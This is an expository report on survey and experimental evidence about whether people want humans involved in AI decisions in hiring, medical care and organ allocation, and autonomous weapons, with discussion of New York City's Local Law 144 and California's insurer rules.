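Human involvement, which here combines the two arrangements with a human, failed because its interval extends past −5. Its advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human in order to catch errors, the advantage should have grown with the error rate. But it hardly moved between 10% and 20%, and the decline was no longer significant in a logit model, which measures changes in the odds of choosing a system instead of percentage points. So Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people care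 less about having a human when a system often makes errors.

The test is most convincing for the appeal, whose value is very unlikely to have risen by more than about 2 points, when a threefold increase would have added 30. The test is much weaker for the bias audit, whose effect at a 10% error rate was only 6.6 points. The interval allows a rise of 3.2 points, which would count as negligible even though it would increase the audit's value by almost half. There was also less reason to expect the audit's value to follow the overall error rate, because an audit looks for differences between groups. For the opt-out, the test is limited because respondents never learned how often the human they could ask for makes mistakes.

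Another comparison counts against the error-correction explanation. A human can catch the AI's wrongful rejections when the AI only makes suggestions, but not when it screens people out first. If that explanation were right, respondents' preference for suggestions over screening should have grown with the error rate, but it stayed at about 3 points.

Even so, Wang and colleagues mention two other explanations that the experiment leaves open. Applicants may doubt that an employer with a bad system would run a good appeal, which would offset the greater need for one. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Respondents knew only that a re-review was available, not how often it succeeded.

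People may also have given each system credit for every good feature without considering how the features affect one another. They would then value an appeal the same amount regardless of the system's other features, whatever their reason for wanting one. Researchers could reduce these doubts by telling participants how many wrongful rejections the appeal reverses and by including a system that makes no mistakes. If people still wanted an appeal from that system, their reason could not be to correct errors.

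Earlier research supports both explanations. Wang and colleagues cite Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), who found that people judged a procedure fairer when they had a say in it, even when it was too late to change the decision. But Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people rated the interpretability of AI decisions as less important when the AI was more accurate, as the error-correction explanation would predict. People still valued interpretability at the highest accuracy, however. Applicants probably want both a say and a way to correct errors, so they would still want an appeal if an employer reduced errors from 30% to 10%.

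### From a survey screen to a real application

Wang and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The respondents' average age was 37, about half already had a job, and all were comfortable enough with computers to answer online surveys. Job seekers who struggle with computers have more to fear from automated screening and might value a human even more. The comparison between features is more reliable than any single figure, because the researchers assigned the features at random and the results barely changed when they removed careless respondents.

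The choices were also hypothetical, and the safeguards had no drawbacks. A real appeal takes time and effort, and the employer may fill the job before anyone reviews it. Applicants might want a human evaluation much less if it took weeks longer than the automated one or if asking for it made them seem difficult. The experiment also didn't specify how good the safeguards would be, so a respondent who chose "meaningful explanation" may have pictured a better one than an employer would write.

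Wang and colleagues did ask whether people would apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring, though this measures only intention. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether such an employer has the right to decide this way, and whether they would apply to one. The averages were 2.85 for legitimacy and 3.24 for applying, but the gap means little by itself because the two questions measure different things. However, 7.8% of respondents, about 150 people, rated legitimacy 1 or 2 and applying 4 or 5, which better suggests that some people would apply even though they doubt the employer's right to decide this way.

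Respondents who thought the practice legitimate were generally more willing to apply, but a minority would apply even though they thought it illegitimate. An employer therefore can't treat a large number of applications as proof that applicants accept its methods. More than a third of the respondents were unemployed, and someone who needs work may apply to any employer that is hiring. Refusing to apply is also a weak form of protest if most large employers use similar software.

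### What New York City requires

New York City has regulated automated hiring for longer than almost anywhere else in the United States, and its rules emphasize the safeguard that affected applicants' choices least. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools employers use to screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded, calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

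The law mainly requires employers to have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced these requirements since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor must calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. The auditor then compares the rates by means of an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. An invented example:

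A tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8.

The ratio compares the share of each group that gets through, but it doesn't measure whether the tool selects qualified people. A tool that wrongly rejected 30% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women could have a perfect ratio of 1. So the audit has no equivalent of the error rate, which affected applicants' choices as much as having a human decide did. It also leaves out age and disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that it had automatically rejected applicants because of their age, which this kind of audit would not have checked for.

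An employer can keep using a tool after a bad audit result. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that DCWP's guidance does not require employers to act on what an audit finds. Ignoring a bad result has become riskier since December 2025, when New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A rejected applicant might now sue over a pattern that an audit had revealed. The change would not help an applicant whom the tool had misjudged if there was no such pattern.

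The notice must tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), describes this as a right to "opt out", but Fox Rothschild's *NYC Publishes Final Rules for Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* points out that employers don't have to provide the alternative. An employer can therefore refuse an applicant's request for a human. The employer can also give notice by posting it on the jobs section of its website, where an applicant who came through another site might never see it.

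The law requires neither a human decision nor an appeal. The notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but not why it rejected a particular applicant. Notice is the second of the law's two main protections, but Wang and colleagues did not test it, so their experiment can't show how much applicants value it. The national surveys suggest that about three-quarters of Americans want notice.

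Audits may still belong in the law. Applicants can see their own rejection but not the hundreds of others that would reveal a pattern, so few could discover discrimination without a check on the whole system. The low effect on choice shows that an audit does little to make people accept a system, but it doesn't measure how well the audit protects them.

### When a human takes an employer outside the law

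Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's narrow interpretation, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people have reached. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that an employer whose managers play the predominant part in the decision does not have to comply.

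Employers who keep humans in charge to avoid the law might be giving applicants more of what they say they want. If the effects in Wang and colleagues' experiment are additive, about 72% of choices would favor a human deciding without a bias audit over an audited AI deciding alone (50 + 28.7 − 6.8).

Each employer decides for itself whether its managers have more influence on the decision than the tool does. An employer that decides they do doesn't have to notify anyone, so applicants don't know there is a tool to ask about. People outside the company can't easily tell whether a recruiter who approves a ranked list in a few minutes is exercising judgment or accepting the tool's ranking. If the review is only nominal, applicants get neither the human decision they wanted nor the audit the law was meant to provide.

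### Two years of enforcement

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when auditors posed as complainants and called 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

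DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that published bias audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the way the results were posted. Nobody had fully investigated these, so the true number could be lower. But the sample would have missed any employer that used a tool and published nothing.

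The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources meant it relied mostly on complaints. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few. But this is poor evidence that employers obey the law, because people who never received a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them. Employers who send no notices may therefore attract the fewest complaints.

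Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and draw on the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt's firm advises employers on these audits, so it has an interest in expecting stricter enforcement, but the refusals they describe suggest that the change in enforcement may be limited.

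The department has become more forceful in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 more staff, a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a policy statement warning companies against harmful uses of algorithms. In September the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale's review of Levine's first ten months mentions Local Law 144 but no case brought under it.

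In October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot and to offer them a way to reach a human. If the city adopts it, someone disputing a bill in New York will have a stronger right to reach a human than a job applicant whom software has rejected.

California has gone further for people who already have jobs. Its No Robo Bosses Act takes effect in July 2027 and requires human involvement when an employer dismisses or disciplines a worker, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI*. If the employer relied mainly on an automated system, it must also give the worker contact details for someone who can answer questions about the decision. These duties concern dismissal and discipline, so they would not help an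 applicant whom the software rejected at the start.

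## Medical treatment and organ allocation

Americans are more open to AI in medicine than in hiring or parole, as long as a person checks its work. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults about eight health care tasks. For each task, respondents could be open to AI doing it alone, open to AI doing it with a final human review, or not open to either. The survey used a probability sample drawn from home addresses across the country, as *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) explains, and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

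| Task | AI alone | AI with a final human review | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Appointment booking | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Note-taking at appointments | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Scan analysis | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Explanation of lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Insurance claim decisions | 5% | 38% | 46% |

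AI with human review is the most popular answer for every task except insurance claims. For diagnosis, 50% accept some role for AI and 41% accept none, so the median respondent with an opinion accepts AI with human review. Rutgers found that the median American opposes any use of AI in parole decisions and is on the border between opposing and accepting it in hiring, so the claim that the public holds a middle position fits diagnosis better than parole or hiring.

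Opinion on AI in insurance claims is closer to opinion on AI in hiring, with 43% accepting some role for AI and 46% accepting none. This may be partly because people trust insurers less than doctors to use AI. At least half of Americans have little or no confidence in how insurers handle AI in health care, compared with 25% for doctors. Insurers also save money by refusing claims, so people may suspect that they would choose software that refuses more.

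When the survey asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, 60% said uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. Since 50% are open to AI making a diagnosis, at least 10% of all respondents (50 + 60 − 100) must be open to that but uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI. Comfort was higher among upper-income adults (43%) than lower-income adults (22%), and among men (36%) than women (24%) (Pew Research Center, 2026).

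### What has changed since 2022

IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) reports that 60% were also uncomfortable in Pew's 2022 survey of 11,004 adults. The share who are comfortable fell from 39% in 2022 to 30% in 2026, but people may not have changed their minds. In 2026, 10% answered "not sure". Hardly anyone could have done so in 2022, when the other two answers accounted for 99% of respondents. Some people who would once have said "comfortable" may now be choosing "not sure".

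Expectations about how AI will affect patients' health changed little overall between 2022 and 2026. The share expecting better outcomes went from 38% to 37%, and the share expecting worse outcomes from 33% to 36%. But the age pattern reversed. In 2022, adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 65 and over to expect worse outcomes (29% compared with 33%), while in 2026 they were more likely to (45% compared with 26%). The 2022 age gap was therefore a poor basis for predicting that opposition would fade as younger generations replaced older ones.

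Worry about privacy has grown. The share who think AI would make patients' records less secure rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who think it would make them more secure fell from 22% to 8%.

### Who has a say

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 53% of respondents answered "not too much" or "none" when asked how much say they have over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, while 17% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit". Sixty-three percent want more say, and 21% are comfortable with what they have. The paper lists the exact wording and answers, and gives earlier figures for chatbot use but none for these questions, which appear to be new, so the results can't show a trend.

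"More say" could mean a right to opt out or just a conversation with the doctor. Either would require patients to know that AI is involved, and many don't. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 46% are unsure whether a provider has ever used AI in their care, while 16% say one has and 37% say none has. The 37% may be mistaken, since patients usually can't tell whether software read an X-ray before the doctor did.

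About 80% of people think a provider should tell them when AI makes a diagnosis, analyses a scan or explains lab results, compared with 64% for prescription refills and 56% for scheduling. The Danish survey found much smaller differences between serious and trivial decisions, possibly because it asked how important each protection was, not just whether people wanted it.

A November 2026 survey suggests that people are much more comfortable with AI making medical decisions when a doctor can intervene. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) describes the survey of 5,330 adults by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America. The survey found that 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a doctor could change or override, compared with 9% if no doctor reviewed them.

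The same survey asked about two arrangements that differ a good deal in practice: one where AI decides and a doctor can override it, and one where the doctor decides with some help from AI.

| Decision | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides with AI's help | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Choosing medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

Patients are about equally comfortable with a doctor who decides with advice from AI and an AI whose decisions a doctor can override. Job applicants also made little distinction between AI that screens people out and AI that only makes suggestions, so people seem to care more about whether a human is involved than about whether the human or the machine acts first. The order may matter a great deal for safety, however, because a doctor who can only override the machine can leave its decision in place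 by doing nothing.

HealthDay reports that 56% of patients were comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, while only 36% of doctors correctly guessed that most of their patients would be. The 20-point gap it reports between patients and doctors compares patients' own comfort with doctors' guesses about their patients, so it does not show that doctors like AI less. Nearly nine in ten of the health care providers surveyed had used AI at work in the past year, though only one in five had formal training in it.

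### Finding the illness and choosing the patient

None of Pew's eight tasks involves choosing between patients. A biopsy or the course of the disease may later prove a diagnosis right or wrong, but no test can show which of two patients should have received a liver they both needed. Doctors can predict how long each would live with and without the transplant, but somebody still has to decide whether to favour the sicker patient or the one who would gain more years.

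Formulas already help decide who receives a donated liver. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, explain that transplant units have ranked patients since the early 2000s by a score that uses three blood tests to predict how urgently each needs a liver. Britain offers livers first to patients on a "super-urgent" list, then ranks the rest by a formula that uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how many more years of life each would gain from a transplant. Clinicians and committees adjust for what the scores leave out. More accurate predictions would improve these rankings, but they would not settle whether years gained should count for more than urgency.

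### How people choose who gets a kidney

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans recruited through Prolific between January and July 2024. Each participant imagined serving as a community member on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They first discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices. The profiles gave the years of life each patient would gain, years on the waiting list, number of dependents, level of obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant and number of serious crimes committed.

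Almost everyone brought up age, and almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. They disagreed about many of the other factors. Many favoured patients with dependents because a transplant would then help more people, while others thought this unfair to people without children. Some would count past drinking or smoking only as a sign of whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings about their health deserved lower priority.

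For one pair of patients, participants who made the same choice gave different reasons. Patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve participants chose A and eight chose B. One chose A because 10 years would let a child grow into a young adult before losing a parent. Another thought the patients' advantages cancelled out and chose A because A had waited longer. If B had waited longer instead, the second participant would presumably have switched to B, but the first might not have.

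People also simplified their decisions by ignoring small differences, or by looking at one fact and considering the others only when the patients were close on it. Four of the 20 changed their minds about what should count while explaining themselves, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. Neither is a sign of carelessness. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models with people on similar dilemmas, notes that hesitation and disagreement are widespread in such research even under controlled conditions.

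### Why they wanted a human, and where AI seemed fairer

At the end of the interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked whether AI could help medical professionals allocate kidneys. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought it might be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight. The researchers write that "most" participants wanted a human to make the final decision, but they identify only six who said so. Seven participants, including two of those six, recommended ways for people to oversee the system. Support for oversight is therefore firmer than support for having a human make the final decision.

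People who worried about AI gave reasons that also came up in the experiments on moral dilemmas. Some feared errors or bias against marginalised groups, and others feared that the system would no longer recognise the value of a life. One person said of AI systems, "They don't have my thought process", and worried that the systems would rank patients by priorities other than his or her own.

Several participants thought AI might be fairer than people, including themselves. Some suspected that being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped a machine would be more objective. Another liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare the human any guilt. That relief from responsibility is what worries people who want someone to be answerable for the decision. If the human making the final decision simply followed the computer to avoid guilt, their review would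 be little more than nominal.

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues found more support for AI in allocation than the kidney interviews or the national surveys would suggest. In their pilot survey of 172 British adults, also recruited through Prolific, 69% found AI at least slightly acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84% in medicine generally. An unpopular system could reduce the supply of livers as well as public trust, but only 11% said using AI this way would make them less likely to donate their organs, while 73% disagreed.

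The respondents' reasons point in two directions:

- 89% thought AI would be more consistent than humans, and 82% thought it would be less biased.
- 73% thought it would be less likely to consider the nuances of an individual case, and 62% thought it would dehumanise health care.

When respondents divided 100 points among five qualities in a decision-maker, they gave more to accuracy, impartiality and consistency than to empathy and interpretability. This makes sense in medicine, because an explanation does not help a patient who dies from a bad decision. However, respondents who expected AI to dehumanise health care or to miss nuances found it less acceptable. Expecting AI to be consistent made no significant difference to its acceptability. People may readily credit machines with consistency but not find it very persuasive.

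The 69% cannot be compared directly with the Rutgers finding that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI alone set priority for a medical procedure. "AI in liver allocation" may mean a system that ranks patients for a committee or one that replaces the committee, and a person could accept the first and reject the second. The British sample was also small and made up of volunteers. Still, the result shows that some people accept a role for AI in moral choices as well as in diagnosis.

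Support for algorithms may be strongest where people distrust the existing way of sharing out something scarce. Johnson (2025) found that parents rated algorithms as a fairer way to allocate school resources than the traditional methods of counsellors' judgment, parents' requests, bureaucratic rules and lotteries. A parent who has seen pushier families get more help has a reason to prefer a formula. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, likewise describe autonomous technology as "a compelling alternative to humans". Favouritism is the obvious danger when a person has to choose between people who all have a claim, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis has no rival patient to favour.

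### Letting the public set the rules

Having a human make the final decision gives people a say in each case. Alternatively, the public could help choose the moral rules that the system follows in every case. The best worked example is kidney exchange, in which two or more patients whose willing donors are not a medical match swap donors so that each gets a suitable kidney. A computer searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several combinations tie for the most transplants but would save different people.

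*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes the priorities in the US national exchange as set by a committee in "an opaque and ad-hoc fashion". Leaving the public out therefore leaves the moral judgments to a few people whose reasoning is hard to see. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) devised a four-step method that draws on ordinary people's judgments instead.

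1. **Choose what may count.** A hundred people read about the waiting list and proposed which characteristics morally ought to affect a patient's priority. Most did not accept race, for example. This step keeps widely rejected characteristics out of the later comparisons.
2. **Compare patients.** Respondents saw pairs of patients who differed only in acceptable characteristics and chose who should get the kidney.
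3. **Fit the weights.** A statistical model gave each type of patient a score that best accounted for everyone's choices.
4. **Break ties.** The computer still found the largest possible number of transplants. The scores mattered only when several combinations reached that number.

The third step used the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the probability that people choose patient i over patient j from their scores, p:

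P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose 75% of respondents choose a patient of type i over one of type j. If j has a score of 1, i must have a score of 3, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If a third type has a score of 2, the model predicts that 60% would choose a patient of type i over one of the third type, because 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6, even if no respondent compared the two.

The fourth step limits the harm popular opinion can do. If one combination provides 11 transplants and another provides 10, the computer chooses the 11, however unpopular those patients are. When Freedman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated exchange, it matched significantly more of the high-scoring patients and fewer of the low-scoring ones. The results depended on the order in which the scores ranked patients and hardly at all on the exact scores. Freedman and colleagues meant to demonstrate a method, and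 they say a real exchange would need to consult medical experts, policymakers, doctors and patients.

### What the scores leave out

The method combines everyone's choices into a single set of scores, so a rule based on those scores can ignore a large minority. In the kidney interviews, 12 people chose patient A and eight chose patient B. From that comparison alone, the Bradley-Terry model would give A one and a half times B's score and predict that 60% of people choose A, which matches the interviews. But a computer that breaks ties by choosing the higher score would pick the patient like A every time, even though 40% of people chose B. A weighted lottery that picked the patient like A in 60% of ties would reflect the division better, but it would treat identical patients differently.

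Keswani and colleagues' main objection is that such models misrepresent how each person thinks. Many researchers use a linear model, which adds up points for each fact about a patient:

Score = a × years gained + b × dependents + c × years waiting

The second child adds as many points as the first, and a year of waiting adds the same amount for everyone. Half of the 20 participants reasoned in ways that break these assumptions. One participant saw little difference between one child losing a parent and two, and so thought that it should matter only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. Some thought that dependents mattered only if they were young. Several gave waiting time more weight once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients live an average of five to 10 years on dialysis, the treatment that does the work of failed kidneys.

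A more flexible model could handle many of these patterns. It could count whether a patient has dependents rather than how many, and add points for waiting time only after five years, though these adjustments would have to differ between participants. People who change their minds are harder to account for. A survey counts their first and later answers as equally good evidence of what they value, but the later answer may be better because they have thought about it. Forced choices are also a problem for participants who want more information before deciding, because their guesses are recorded as preferences.

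These objections are stronger against using a model to replace human judgment than against using it to break ties. A linear model that predicts most choices correctly may get few outcomes wrong even though it misrepresents people's reasons, but 20 interviews cannot show how many. People also disagree about which facts should count. Some participants in the kidney study would have considered serious violent crimes, whereas most respondents to the liver survey thought past crime was irrelevant. The moral rules obtained from the public therefore depend on who is asked and how, and Keswani and colleagues recommend supplementing surveys with discussion, possibly in citizens' assemblies.

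### Two citizens' juries in 2019

In early 2019, health researchers in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, convened two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each had 18 members, chosen to reflect the population, who heard from experts, questioned them and deliberated before voting. The juries met for five days to consider how much accuracy people should give up to get an explanation of an AI system's decisions.

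For each of four uses, the jurors chose between three systems, ranging from a less accurate one that could fully explain its decisions to a highly accurate one that could not explain them at all. The uses were diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme. The jurors favoured accuracy in the two health cases, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy in the other two.

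Their reasons help explain the difference. For health, they considered what a wrong decision would do to the patient. A patient with a stroke, for example, mainly needs the right treatment quickly. For jobs and criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help a person do better next time and help others detect bias. A rejected job applicant, for instance, can use an explanation to improve a CV.

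Kidney matching means choosing between patients, yet the jurors treated it much like diagnosis. They may have seen it as a technical problem of finding the best biological match, which would make accuracy the obvious priority. If the researchers had asked whether a parent should get a kidney before someone who had waited longer, "accuracy" would have had no clear meaning, and jurors might have demanded reasons.

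Discussion can give people time to discover such questions. In an opinion poll, somebody who has never thought about the trade-off can ask for both accuracy and an explanation, while the jurors had to choose after hearing the case for each. However, 36 people are too few to estimate national opinion precisely, and their conclusions may depend on which experts spoke and how the organisers framed the choice. The juries also met before chatbots could produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, so jurors today might worry more about whether an explanation is true.

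### California's rule for health insurers

Health insurers often refuse to pay for care because they consider it medically unnecessary, and this is the medical decision on which Americans are least willing to accept AI. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred AI and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care for that reason. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

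The law followed a dispute about insurers that used software to refuse claims in bulk. In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests and procedures that did not match Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients in California sued the company in July 2023.

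The doctors at Cigna were licensed, and California already reserved refusals on medical grounds for licensed professionals, so a law that only required a human decision would have changed little. More usefully, the new law requires the reviewer to consider the individual patient, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. It also forbids a tool from relying solely on data about groups of patients, and allows regulators to inspect the tool. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle, so a regulator would have to examine how an insurer's staff work to find out whether they are deciding cases or just signing off on them.

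California's existing rules also require insurers to give reasons for a refusal and let patients appeal to an independent medical review, in which outside doctors examine the case again. The review can correct a refusal whether the original mistake came from the software or the doctor. The notice requirement is weaker, because insurers must describe their use of AI in their written policies but don't have to tell each patient that AI was used in a particular refusal.

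The law's effect on refusals is hard to measure from outside, because it does not require insurers to publish how many refusals began with an algorithm, how long reviewers spent on them or how often reviewers disagreed with the tool. Even if refusals fell, the law might not be the cause, since insurers change their coverage rules for other reasons. The law also does not protect many Californians whose insurers use the same kind of software, because federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills directly.

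## Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Appeals and explanations cannot help someone it has killed, so surveys on these weapons focus almost entirely on one safeguard, a human decision before the attack. Most Americans want that safeguard. The size of the majority depends on whether pollsters ask about the human decision, AI choosing targets, or building the weapons at all.

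### American polls in 2026

Three polls from February and March 2026 differ in sponsor and method. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) covered 1,976 adults online for a technology policy think tank. The company also interviewed 2,200 adults online for *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for limits on military AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled a random sample of 1,397 people by telephone.

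| Question | Poll | Favour the limit on AI | Oppose the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a human always make the final decision before any lethal force? | Morning Consult | 79% | not reported |
| Should military policy require an operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill? | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 73% | 13% |
| Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life? | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 57% | 29% |
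| Should the US develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons? | Morning Consult | 62% | 21% |
| Should the military use AI to select targets? | Quinnipiac University | 51% | 36% |

The same people answered the second and third questions, which are close to opposites, yet 73% would require a human's approval and only 57% reject a weapon that decides alone. Some respondents probably agree with any proposal put to them, which would raise the 73% and lower the 57%. The third question may also have confused people because it began "Do you believe" but offered degrees of agreement as answers.

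Quinnipiac's question does not specify whether an officer would approve the targets, so the 51% who object may include people who oppose AI even as an adviser. Adults born in 1997 or later oppose AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 support it by 47% to 32%.

Of all respondents, 49% would allow research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and 13% would allow neither, so 62% in total oppose deployment. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to favour deployment (35% against 16%), but 81% of each party want a human to make the final decision.

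Most Americans objected to autonomous weapons when they were still hypothetical, and most still did in 2022. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55% of Americans opposed them and 26% were in favour (*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2013). In November 2022, YouGov found that 58% thought it morally unacceptable for a military robot to be able to decide whether to kill someone, and 21% thought it acceptable. Among current and former military personnel, 37% found it acceptable. The questions were worded too differently to measure a trend, but the results give no sign that Americans have grown used to the idea.

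### A principle and a case in nine countries

Outside the United States, Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch had found about 61% of respondents opposed to autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a less hostile public. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

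The table gives the average ratings in six of the countries for that system and for one that only suggests attacks during combat. The last column shows how strongly respondents agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI suggests attacks | AI destroys enemy units alone | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|
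| United Kingdom | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Finland | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| China | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Respondents strongly endorsed the principle, but everywhere except Britain they rated a weapon that violates it slightly above the midpoint of 4 on average. The example was mild because the system was defensive and respondents may have taken "enemy units" to mean vehicles or drones rather than people.

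The ratings also leave out everyone who answered "cannot assess". In the United States, 928 people gave an opinion on the principle but only 779 rated the weapon. Across the nine countries, people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the six uses, so the averages probably overstate acceptance.

Americans were also sharply divided over the weapon. The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.97, almost exactly what it would be if all seven answers had been equally popular.

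People who thought AI benefits society were much more willing to accept the autonomous system. This belief predicted ratings about four times as strongly as moral opposition to lethal autonomy did. When all six uses were combined, moral opposition made almost no difference, so someone who rejects a machine that kills on its own may be quite comfortable with AI reading satellite images.

### Soldiers' lives, accuracy and rivals

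The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. In his experiment, support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that he had tested only favourable contexts, such as when the weapons saved soldiers' lives or were more effective. He had not tested civilian deaths or a malfunctioning robot, which her respondents had named as reasons to change their minds. Horowitz's results therefore show that some contexts can raise support for these weapons, but not how easily others would lower it.

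For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, researchers varied the danger to civilians among 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a United Nations force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone whose remote pilot picks the target and one whose computer program does. With no information about errors, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The study reports the other groups' answers as odds ratios, from which the approximate shares follow:

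| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Prefer the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher with the human pilot | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for the autonomous weapon from a small minority to a majority, but a larger advantage did not raise it significantly further. About a third still wanted the human pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, 28% likewise chose the human doctor despite the doctor's worse record.

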